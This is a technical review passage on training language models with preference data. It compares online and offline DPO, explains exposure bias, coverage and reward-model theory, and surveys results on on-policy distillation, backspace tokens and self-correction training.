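Their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model support this. With one dataset, half-online DPO scored 19.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and plain SFT on the chosen responses scored 18.7%. With another, the scores were 37.6% and 35.8%. So even when the policy writes half the text, training can amount to teacher forcing on responses the policy didn't write, which brings exposure bias with it.

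Pan and colleagues use the term "exposure bias" for a different experiment, in which they mixed the policy's own rejected responses into an offline dataset. Mixing in a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Because the mixing changes both the prefixes and the source of the rejected responses, we can't attribute the gain to reduced exposure bias alone.

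Likelihood displacement can also cause exposure bias. Once the runaway policy generates C nine times in ten, most of its prefixes come from a response that isn't in the dataset. Further passes over A and B would not train it on any prefix found only in C.

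## Does training on the model's own responses work better, and why?

Training on the policy's own responses usually works better than training on stored ones, provided the starting model already writes reasonably well. This is puzzling because a reward model trained on the same stored pairs normally labels the new responses, so online training uses no more human judgments than offline training.

### The comparisons of 2024

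Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, varied how out of date the policy's training responses were. They sampled a batch of responses from the policy, then trained it on them in portions of fixed size. When the batch is large, the policy has changed by the time it trains on the last portions.

On a toy problem with ten-token responses and a known reward, smaller and fresher batches learned faster. Stale responses did much less harm when the reference model already tended to write the best responses. The same pattern appeared in language models rewarded for the length of their responses. Fresher batches clearly helped PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, when the reward favored very short responses, which the reference model rarely wrote, but hardly mattered when the reward favored average length. PPO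 could also take eight training steps on each sample about as safely as one, because it limits updates on responses that have become unlikely. A simpler method without this safeguard benefited from a second step but was harmed by many.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training with the same loss, IPO. They used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human judges to relabel the response pairs in four public datasets. For offline training, they trained the policy directly on those pairs. For online training, they first fitted a preference model to the same pairs, then used it to label pairs sampled from the policy. The policies and the preference model each had 770 million parameters.

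At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training. Its best win rate was also higher on all four datasets. The gap was large for summarization and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and general chat. Poor tuning of the offline runs probably doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths offline but only one configuration online. The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters.

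The offline policies were nevertheless better at the task they had trained on, ranking 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, while the online policies stayed around or below 50%. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little relation to win rate. A developer who chose between two checkpoints by their accuracy on stored pairs could easily pick the one that writes worse responses.

### Why the two routes should give the same policy

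Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions the detour through a reward model changes nothing. The argument is short when written for the RLHF objective:

1. DPO gives each response the score $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ and finds the policy $\hat\pi$ whose scores make the recorded choices most probable.
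2. Suppose a reward model can represent exactly the same set of scores. Fitting it to the same pairs with the same loss gives $\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\hat\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$.
3. Reinforcement learning then maximizes, for each prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\hat\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)$$

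This is highest when $\pi = \hat\pi$, so online training ends at the policy DPO already found. Swamy and colleagues first prove the result with an entropy bonus in place of the reference model. For the version with a reference model, they also assume that the policy class contains the best unrestricted solution.

The result holds for any number of pairs, whichever responses they cover. But it concerns the set of best solutions, and there may be many. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the pairs don't determine C's score, so a reward model and a DPO policy could fit the pairs equally well and still disagree about C. In practice, training may also stop short of a best solution, or learn one kind of model more accurately than the other.

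### Holding the optimizer fixed

Swamy and colleagues tested how far practice departs from the proof by using DPO for both routes. They trained models from Pythia, a family of small open models, to summarize Reddit posts. Offline DPO used the human preference pairs. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became the new pair. The policy and reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, and the training settings were identical.

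Online DPO led by 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, and the lead stayed about the same when the researchers shrank the preference dataset. An online round also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human labels. They then tested several explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training takes more steps | Give both versions the same number of steps | The gap remained |
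| Online training exploits quirks of GPT-4o | Measure the fit to the data and the KL penalty instead | The online round still helped |
| Extra samples make the search easier, even without new information | Nearly triple the data with new prompts | Almost no further gain |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Replace the stored pairs with pairs written only by the starting model | An online round after offline DPO still helped |

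These tests make it less likely that the explanations are complete. For instance, the prompt experiment shows that more samples of the same kind don't help much, but it doesn't show what the first set contributed.

### Do the policy's own prefixes explain the gain?

If exposure bias causes the gap, the benefit should come from training on prefixes that the policy produces. Swamy and colleagues doubt this because sampling from the policy creates no new information about human preferences, and because a language model can't delete a mistake, so it is unclear what it would learn about recovery.

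Neither objection is decisive. A model that has written "She poured the cup" can still continue with "of tea". The absence of new information limits what an ideal learner could gain, but a real network has to learn something useful in a limited number of training steps.

Tang and colleagues tested freshness more directly. They saved every pair from an online run, in order, and trained a new copy of the starting model on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Shuffling them keeps the prompts, responses and labels the same, but the policy no longer trains on text it would currently write.

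Training on the shuffled data was little better than ordinary offline training, except on the general chat dataset. The preference model had labeled the shuffled pairs too, so its labels aren't enough to explain the online advantage in this test. The range of responses in the data isn't enough either. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that training text can be slightly out of date.

But a further result suggests that stale prefixes are not the main problem with stale text. When the test was repeated with a loss that only raises the probability of the better response in each pair, shuffled data did about as well as online training, although its prefixes were just as stale. The harm therefore seems to depend on also lowering the probability of the worse response. One plausible reason is that lowering the probability of a response the policy no longer writes has little direct benefit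 but may shift probability to responses that nobody has rated.

In the summarization experiments, the first online round did only about as well as offline DPO when the starting model had written all the stored pairs. The online round then essentially replaced GPT-4o's labels on such pairs with a reward model's. The comparison slightly favors offline DPO because GPT-4o was also the final judge, but it also suggests that much of the first round's original advantage came from training on the model's own responses.

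Tang and colleagues found something similar when they varied which models generated the responses in offline pairs. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better than pairs generated entirely by later, stronger policies. Exposure bias could explain this result, but responses unlike the model's own may also be hard to learn from for other reasons.

### Coverage

Coverage measures how well the stored responses represent those a policy might write. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that offline methods need much more of it. They assume that the stored responses came from the reference model. Global coverage then means that every possible policy $\pi$ satisfies

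$$\max_{x, y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{global}}$$

Local coverage asks for such a limit, $C_{\text{local}}$, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Let $\eta$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference model. Compared with the best possible policy, the shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most of order

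$$C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\eta} \;\text{ for DPO}, \qquad C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\eta} \;\text{ for RLHF}$$

RLHF can rely on local coverage because its objective keeps the policy close to the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, no policy can improve the average score over the reference model by more than $2R$. The reference model has a KL penalty of zero, so a policy that beats it on the full objective must have $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le 2R$.

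DPO has no such limit, because it evaluates the policy only on stored responses. Song and colleagues show that a DPO policy can predict rewards accurately on these and still assign probability to a response the reference model never produces, which makes the KL divergence infinite. This is an extreme version of the runaway policy in the A, B, C example.

Language models give every response some probability, so global coverage holds, but with an enormous constant. The local constant can also be enormous. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL limit is 20 nats. By the paper's formula, this allows a response with probability 0.5 to be about $e^{40}$ times as likely as under the reference model. The theorem explains why online methods can be safer, but it is little help in estimating how much safer they are for a real model.

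Poor coverage doesn't always lead to a bad result either. Song and colleagues give an example in which three responses have features $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 1)$, and each starts with a probability of one third. Suppose the data cover only the first two responses and favor the second. If training moves one unit of weight from the first feature to the second, the probabilities become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both responses in the data become less likely, and the unseen third becomes more likely. Developers want this if the third response really is the best. A similar mechanism made "Yes" more likely after training on "No" over "Never", but the outcome there was worse.

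### Adding unlabeled responses to DPO

Estimating the KL penalty requires running the policy, but the responses don't need labels. Song and colleagues used this to build a hybrid method that applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and a KL penalty to fresh, unlabeled responses. It needs no reward model. They called it HyPO, but it is unrelated to the change to DPO's reference term described earlier, which has the same name.

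On the Reddit summarization task, GPT-4 judged the summaries:

| Pythia model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | Hybrid | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | Hybrid | 50.5% | 49.0 |

These gains of 4 to 6 points are good evidence that using the policy's own responses can help without a reward model. But the gains came from a penalty for moving away from the reference model, not from practice in continuing flawed prefixes well. The hybrid method still had a lower win rate than PPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the starting model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while the hybrid method scored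 8.09.

Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, since adding a KL penalty to DPO has not fully closed the gap with online methods. They also point out that their offline and online runs used the same regularizer. This second argument is weaker because the same regularizer can constrain an online policy more effectively. When the DPO loss uses fresh pairs, its built-in regularization acts on responses the policy currently generates.

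### Is a reward model easier to learn than a policy?

Swamy and colleagues instead favor the explanation that checking an answer is easier than producing one in many problems, such as Sudoku. A reward model only has to score finished responses, so learning it may take less data than learning a policy. Online training then searches only among policies that are optimal under a fairly simple reward model, while DPO searches among all policies that fit the preference pairs.

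If DPO-style training could be restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, it would provably find the same policy as RLHF. The proof assumes that the policy class contains the exact optimum for the fitted reward. The only known practical way to impose the restriction is to fit a reward model and then optimize the policy against it.

The policy's task is harder because each token's score has to anticipate what may follow. With an entropy bonus in place of the reference model, the ideal score of a token is

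$$Q(x, y_{\le t}) = \log \sum_{z} \exp r(x, y_{\le t} z)$$

where $z$ runs over every possible continuation. Suppose that after "She poured the", the word "tea" can lead to one sentence with reward 3 and another with reward 0, while "cup" can lead to sentences with rewards 2 and 0. The scores are about 3.05 for "tea" and 2.13 for "cup", which gives "tea" a probability of 0.72. A reward model never needs these sums, because it scores a sentence after all its words are known.

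The reward model results match what this account predicts. A model that scored whole summaries predicted held-out preferences better than one whose score had to be a sum of token log-probabilities. Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities, as DPO does, reduced accuracy further. The models ranked in the same order when used to pick the best of many new summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

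Swamy and colleagues then looked for tasks where the advantage should disappear. With two-word summaries, where writing a summary is hardly more complicated than judging one, an online round after offline DPO added only about 1 point. When they used ROUGE-L as the reward, so that judging well required knowing the reference summary, the online round added nothing.

Both results fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations. A two-word summary has almost no model-written prefix, so exposure bias would also have little effect. And a reward model that isn't given the reference summary can't reliably predict ROUGE-L for a new response, so its feedback should be poor whatever causes the usual gain from online training. Stronger evidence for the theory is that whole-response reward models learned more from the same pairs.

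### Distilling the reward model into offline training

If the reward model is what matters, a developer could use it without generating any new responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tried this with a method called DP3O. They train a separate preference model on the stored pairs, then use its estimate $\hat p$ of the chance that the chosen response is better. The loss for each pair is

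$$-q \log p_\pi - (1 - q)\log(1 - p_\pi), \qquad q = \alpha + (1 - \alpha)\,\hat p$$

where $p_\pi$ is the same chance according to the DPO policy and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original label keeps. With $\alpha = 1$, this is ordinary DPO. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\hat p = 0.6$, the loss is lowest at $p_\pi = 0.6$, so the policy has no reason to keep widening the gap between two nearly equal responses.

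The main test used conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A 7-billion-parameter model supplied the true preferences, and 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models learned from them. The iterative version repeated online DPO for three rounds.

| Method | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the dataset's chosen responses | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 0.92 hours |
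| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 84.3% | 61.1% | 2.67 hours |

The paper calls DP3O comparable to iterative DPO, but DP3O closes only about half the gap between them when the two win rates are averaged. It closes about 40% against the stronger opponent, the dataset's chosen responses.

Half the gap is still a substantial share for a method that trains the policy only on stored text. Softer labels alone don't explain the benefit, since two methods that softened all labels by a fixed amount did worse than DPO. Using a DPO policy as the teacher also worked less well than using the separate preference model. When labels were randomly flipped, a DPO-style model could memorize the noise but the separate preference model could not, which may help explain why the preference model generalized better.

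The gains were smaller in larger models. On AlpacaEval 2, DP3O scored 17.6% to DPO's 15.1% for Mistral-7B, and 19.3% to 18.2% for Llama-3-8B. Besides using fewer resources than iterative DPO, DP3O was less affected by unreliable labels. With 45% of the preferences reversed, its average win rate was 39.9%, compared with 11.3% for iterative DPO, which kept training the model on the preference model's errors.

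### When the model's own responses make things worse

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* reports that whether training on a model's own responses works better depends on the starting model. In each of two rounds, the researchers trained three models on either stored pairs or pairs the model had written. The same preference model labeled every pair, so the label source can't explain the differences. They scored the models by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

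| Starting point | Before the round | After stored pairs | After the model's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, fine-tuned | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Zephyr after stored pairs | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Zephyr after its own pairs | 13.7% | 22.2% | 19.2% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from training on its own responses as from training on stored pairs. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own responses as from stored pairs, and Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own responses. But after Zephyr had trained for one round on stored pairs, its own responses worked much better than stored pairs.

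The paper explains this by dividing training into two stages. A weak model rarely writes a good response, so ranking its responses teaches it little about what people want. In this "preference injection" stage, it benefits from varied examples written by others. Once it writes good responses fairly often, it enters a "preference fine-tuning" stage, where the quality of the examples matters more than their variety.

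To test the account, the researchers trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than the stored ones but less varied. In the first round, Llama-3's responses added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the stored pairs. In the second round, after training on stored pairs, Llama-3's responses added 8.6 points, more stored pairs added 3.0, and Zephyr's own responses added 12.5. Llama-3 had a higher score than Zephyr at the time, so response quality alone probably doesn't explain why Zephyr learned more from its own text.

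Developers can choose between training on the policy's own responses and training on stored ones with little compute. They use a preference model to compare the two sets of responses to the same prompts, then train on the set that wins more often. The policy's responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. The test correctly predicted that Llama-3 would improve more from its own responses, and the other two from stored ones. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs, when Zephyr's responses won 58% of comparisons but stored pairs improved it more.

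The test only measures which responses the preference model scores higher, so accepting it doesn't require believing in two distinct stages. It also correctly predicted that stored pairs would work better for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. Results with a different loss, SLiC-HF, were mostly similar, except that Llama-3's score collapsed from 28.9% to 12.7% when it trained on its own responses after a round on stored ones.

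### The quality of the chosen responses

Pan and colleagues offer a simpler reason why some models do badly when trained on their own responses. In their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO's results depended mainly on how good the chosen responses were. They used a reward model to sort several responses to each prompt into five quality levels, then varied the quality of either the chosen or the rejected response while keeping the other fixed.

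When the rejected response was always the worst one, raising the quality of the chosen response from low to best increased the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best one, changing the rejected response moved the score only between 33.6% and 36.5%. In another test, keeping the chosen responses the same and widening the quality gap with worse rejected ones added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

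When a weak policy writes both responses, even the chosen one may be poor. This fits Phi-2's decline and Zephyr's slow start, as well as the earlier finding that a small share of policy-written rejected responses helped much more when the chosen responses were good. In that experiment, raising the policy's share from 10% to 20% brought no further gain. With good chosen responses, the mixture slightly improved scores on school mathematics but lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by about 2 points.

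High-quality responses aren't sufficient, though. Tang and colleagues built an offline dataset of response pairs from the final policies of their online runs. These responses were far better than the starting model's, but training on them offline improved that model only slightly. The two studies differ in model size, loss and the contrast within pairs, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. A likely explanation is that the final policies had moved so far from the starting model that it could not easily learn from their responses.

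### Reweighting stored pairs

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) is designed to provide some of the benefit of training on new responses from the model without generating any. It multiplies each stored pair's DPO loss by a weight that depends on how probable the two responses are under the current policy. Pairs that resemble what the policy would write therefore count for more, and the weights change as the policy changes.

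In principle, one could make stored data behave like fresh samples on average by weighting each response by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the source that produced it. For long texts, these ratios are too extreme to use. If the log-ratios of two 200-token responses differ by 0.1 nats per token, one response gets about 485 million times the weight of the other. Practical weights have to vary much less, so they only approximate fresh sampling. Reweighting also can't supply responses that are missing from the dataset.

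A test in speech synthesis shows this limit. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) paired real recordings, as chosen responses, with a speech model's own output, as rejected responses. The model generates speech as a sequence of tokens, so the same losses apply. Before training, 3.87% of the words in its speech were wrong, according to a speech recognizer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the error rate rose to 4.59% after DPO and 4.81% after WPO. With $\beta = 0.01$, it rose to 29.8% and 25.6%. Two losses that score the chosen and rejected responses separately kept the error rate below 3.8% at both values of $\beta$.

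In this case, reweighting didn't correct the mismatch between the recordings and the model. The result comes from single runs of one speech model, with no claim of statistical significance, so it is weak evidence about WPO for chatbots, where the stored responses may be much closer to the policy's own.

### What recent recipes use

Published practice in 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Swamy and colleagues observe that the most capable models were almost always trained with a separate reward model and then online reinforcement learning. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 also learned from their own responses, but with checkable answers instead of preferences.

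Recipes based on DPO vary more. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* notes that some developers train on the policy's responses from the start, while others warm up on stored pairs first. The Llama-3 and Zephyr results suggest that either approach can be right, depending on the starting model. Pan and colleagues say that policy-written responses commonly make up 10% to 20% of the data, and cite earlier reports that relying too heavily on them makes training unstable.

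Developers of speech models face the same choice. Vu and colleagues describe recent systems, including GLM-TTS and IndexTTS 2.5, that optimize rewards for qualities such as recognition accuracy. Other developers rank a model's own outputs with automatic measures and build preference pairs from the rankings. Several studies found that ranked model outputs worked better as chosen responses than real recordings did, even though recordings seem the natural standard of quality.

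### An experiment to separate prefixes from the reward model

Ordinary online DPO changes both the responses and the source of the labels. A cleaner design would vary them separately:

| | Labels from the original judge | Labels from a reward model trained on the stored pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | Offline DPO | Offline DPO with the reward model's labels |
| Fresh responses | Online DPO with the original judge | Ordinary online DPO |

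Comparing the rows shows the effect of the responses, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the reward model. All four versions should use the same prompts, number of updates, and method of selecting pairs, since choosing the best and worst of 25 responses gives online training a separate advantage. Using a large model as the judge, as in the experiments by Tang et al. and Zhang et al., makes it affordable to label new responses in every round.

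Existing results fill in parts of this table. The Llama-3 experiment compares the two rows with the label source fixed, and training on the model's own responses scores 6 points higher. The DP3O experiment comes close to comparing the columns for stored responses, although it uses probabilities instead of labels, and using the reward model adds about 5 points on average. Both factors therefore seem to contribute, but we can't tell which effect is larger because the experiments used different models and tests.

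The table alone can't isolate the effect of exposure bias, because fresh responses differ from stored ones in more than their prefixes. A second experiment could do so by splitting each response into a prefix and an ending. For each prompt, developers would take one prefix from the current policy and another from the dataset. The same outside model would write two endings for each prefix, and the same judge would rank each pair. Developers would then train the policy with the DPO loss computed only on the endings.

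One group of policies would train on endings to responses they had begun themselves, with new beginnings each round, and the other would train on endings to stored beginnings. The endings would come from the same source for both groups, and the judge and loss would also be the same. If the first group then wrote better long responses on its own, the likely reason would be the beginnings it trained on. The two groups' beginnings would need to be of similar quality, because otherwise the first group might just be practicing on harder cases.

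## Can a model learn to recover from its own errors?

Swamy and colleagues doubt that training a language model on its own text teaches it to recover from errors because, unlike a driver who can practice steering back to the middle of the road, the model can't delete a wrong word.

Recovery doesn't always require deletion. A model can use later text to repair an error, by continuing "She poured the cup" with "of tea" or by pointing out a wrong step in a long solution and redoing it. Swamy and colleagues also allow for an exception in which the model can delete what it has written.

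### A backspace for language models

*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) adds a backspace to the tokens a model can produce. A model that has written "She poured the cup" can delete "cup" and write "tea".

Ordinary text contains no backspaces to learn from, so Cundy and Ermon occasionally inserted a random token into a training text, followed by a backspace. The target at the point of insertion was still the correct next token, so the model practiced deleting errors without learning to make them.

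They also replaced the teacher-forcing loss. Let $\rho_{\text{data}}(s, a)$ be how often the data contain prefix $s$ followed by action $a$, and let $\rho_\pi(s, a)$ be the same for text the model generates, with later steps counting slightly less in both. Their loss uses the chi-squared divergence between the data and an equal mixture of the two, which simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{s, a} \frac{\big(\rho_{\text{data}}(s, a) - \rho_\pi(s, a)\big)^2}{\rho_{\text{data}}(s, a) + \rho_\pi(s, a)}$$

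A step that never occurs in the data adds half its frequency in the model's text to the loss, whereas teacher forcing has no term for such steps. Suppose the model writes a wrong word at step 10 of 100. Without a backspace, that step and the 90 after it fall outside the data, but if the model can delete the word right away, at most the wrong word and its deletion fall outside.

Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 5,000 arithmetic questions in various number bases. Their method produced more correct answers than standard training, but the advantage was small when they trained without inserted errors, because the model then had no examples of deletion to learn from. In all four published examples, the model deleted the wrong digits from the partial answer it was given, but it did not always reach the right answer afterwards.

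They also tested the method on web text, using MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely generated text resembles human text. Standard training scored 0.85, standard training with a backspace 0.84, a method that only penalizes repetition 0.89, and the full method 0.91. The backspace didn't help on its own, but they didn't test the new loss without it, so the results don't show how much deletion contributed to the full method's score.

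### On-policy distillation

To learn to repair errors in later text, a model needs some signal about what to write after an error. On-policy distillation gets this signal from a stronger model. The student model writes a response, and the teacher model gives its own next-token distribution at every prefix of that response. This makes it DAgger's closest descendant, with the teacher as the expert. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, write the loss as

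$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Teacher-forced distillation adds up a similar divergence over the prefixes of a stored response.

Many implementations compute a training signal only for the token the student wrote, as the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Suppose that after "She poured the cup" the student gives "into" a probability of 0.5 and "of" 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.8. The signal is then −2.3 if the student writes "into" and +2.1 if it writes "of". A 500-token response gets 500 such signals, each tied to a particular prefix, whereas a preference label is a single judgment about two whole responses.

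The per-token signal also leaves out a word's effect on later tokens, because the usual gradient treats the student's prefixes as fixed. The teacher's low probability for "cup" makes the student less likely to produce that word, but any problems the word causes later in the sentence have no such effect.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to quantized models, whose weights take up less memory because developers store them at low precision. They first used teacher-forced distillation to repair the damage from quantization, then on-policy distillation. These are the results for Qwen3-0.6B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

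| | Original model | Quantized, after teacher-forced distillation | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses ending in repetition | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Responses that hit the length limit | 27% | 95% | 53% |
| Correct answers | 27.2% | 10.4% | 24.2% |

The on-policy stage also rewarded correct answers and used the larger Qwen3-1.7B as this student's teacher, so these gains don't come from the change of prefixes alone. On average across four models and two levels of precision, the quantized models retained 35% of their original MATH-500 performance before the on-policy stage and 70% after it. Continuing teacher-forced distillation for the same number of steps helped much less.

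On-policy distillation doesn't always outperform teacher-forced distillation. In *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation*, Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found that students trained on-policy scored higher on school mathematics (35.1% versus 33.4%) but solved fewer programming problems on the first attempt (22.9% versus 26.8%). They attribute the weaker result to poor text generated by the student early in training. One student generated a plan to subtract the pine trees from the total, then stopped without doing so.

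Their version of the loss puts the teacher's distribution first in the KL divergence, which produces very large gradients when the student gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. To fix this, they multiply the teacher's probabilities by a power of the student's, so the target at first favors tokens that are plausible under both models. The exponent shrinks to zero during training. This change raised the two scores to 39.9% and 29.0%.

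### When the teacher can't recover either

A teacher may also give poor guidance on text it would never have written. *Backtracking When It Strays* calls this reversed exposure bias. Part of its evidence is that students gave their own tokens a higher probability than the teachers did. But this has to happen on average, however good the guidance is, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T) \ge 0$$

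It only shows that the two models disagree.

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has more direct evidence. When a teacher had to finish a student's partial solutions, its accuracy fell rapidly toward the student's as these got longer. A capable teacher could in principle notice the error and start again, so the teacher also failed to recover. Cheng and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy when they showed reasoning models an incorrect solution.

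The same paper restricted the training signal to part of each response. With Qwen3-0.6B as the student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, training on only the first 30% of tokens worked about as well as training on all of them, while the student learned almost nothing from the last 30%. This does not fit well with a simple exposure bias account, in which late prefixes should need the most practice because they least resemble the student's earlier training data. Late prefixes may well need that practice, but the teacher's guidance is worst on them. The last part of a solution may also have little influence on whether the answer is right.

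One remedy gives tokens a weight that starts at 1.5 and falls to 1 as disagreement between the student and teacher models accumulates. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, the student scored 49.3% on the 2025 AIME after ten training steps, compared with 42.4% without the weights. By the end of training the lead was only 1.7 points, so the weights mainly made learning faster.

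*Backtracking When It Strays* proposes a more elaborate remedy, which produces examples of recovery for ordinary SFT:

1. The student solves a problem step by step, and the program scores each step by how probable the teacher finds it.
2. If a score falls below a threshold, the program looks back for the step where the score dropped most sharply. The threshold is lower where the teacher is uncertain, since several continuations may be acceptable there.
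3. The teacher continues from just before that step, so it doesn't have to work from the student's error.
4. The program joins the student's flawed attempt to the teacher's continuation with a word such as "However".

A 4-billion-parameter student trained on these texts averaged 66.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 52.8% after SFT on the teacher's own solutions and 59.4% for the best rival method. To see whether the errors were useful, the researchers also trained a student on texts without the flawed part. It scored 32.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 34.2% for the full method. The difference is five correct answers in 240 attempts, but the full method also gained about two points on two other tests, so practice in correcting errors probably helps a little. In a separate comparison with smaller models, the method performed about as well as a variant of on-policy distillation.

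### Which errors need recovery?

Some departures from the teacher do no harm. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, prove an upper bound on exposure bias that takes this into account. They measure exposure bias as the student's extra divergence from the teacher on its own prefixes. Under some technical conditions, it is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_T}\left[\sum_a \kappa(a \mid s)\, \big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_T(a \mid s)\big| + C \Big(\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_T(a \mid s)\big|\Big)^2\right]$$

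Here $\kappa(a \mid s)$ is the extra divergence from writing token $a$ after prefix $s$ when the teacher writes everything else. It plays much the same role as $u$ in the DAgger bound, but it applies to one token at one prefix.

After "She poured the", the word "hot" is harmless because "tea" can still follow, but "cup" leads to text the student handles badly. If $\kappa$ is 0.1 for "hot" and 5 for "cup", and the student gives each word a probability 0.1 higher than the teacher does, "hot" contributes 0.01 to the first term and "cup" contributes 0.5.

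Wang and colleagues use this to explain why a student trained on both the teacher's sampled tokens and its full next-token distributions did better than a student trained on either alone, despite matching the teacher less closely on the teacher's text. The student trained on both had lower exposure bias. They argue that sampled tokens teach the student to avoid risky alternatives where the next word must be exact, while full distributions preserve variety elsewhere.

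For a 3-billion-parameter student, the combination scored 1.43% higher on average than on-policy distillation and used 9.7 times less compute. A model can therefore reduce its exposure to its own errors by avoiding the few that matter most, without practicing recovery. But $\kappa$ measures divergence from the teacher, not correctness, so a harmless change of style could count as risky. Using the combined targets on the student's own prefixes also improved on ordinary on-policy distillation, so the two approaches can be used together.

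### Training a model to correct its own answers

A model can also learn self-correction from rewards, without a teacher. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems. After each first answer, they told it there might be an error and asked it to try again. The instruction was the same whether or not the first answer was right. The last two columns below give shares of all problems.

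| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SFT on the model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| SFT on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe, their reinforcement learning method | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

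Fine-tuning on recorded corrections fell short partly because the recorded errors differed from those the trained model made. During training on paired answers, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts but worse at correcting its own. In programming, a model trained this way repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, and SCoRe repaired 60.6%. But when each revised its own programs, revision lowered the share of correct programs by 1.8 percentage points for the fine-tuned model and raised it by 12.2 points for SCoRe.

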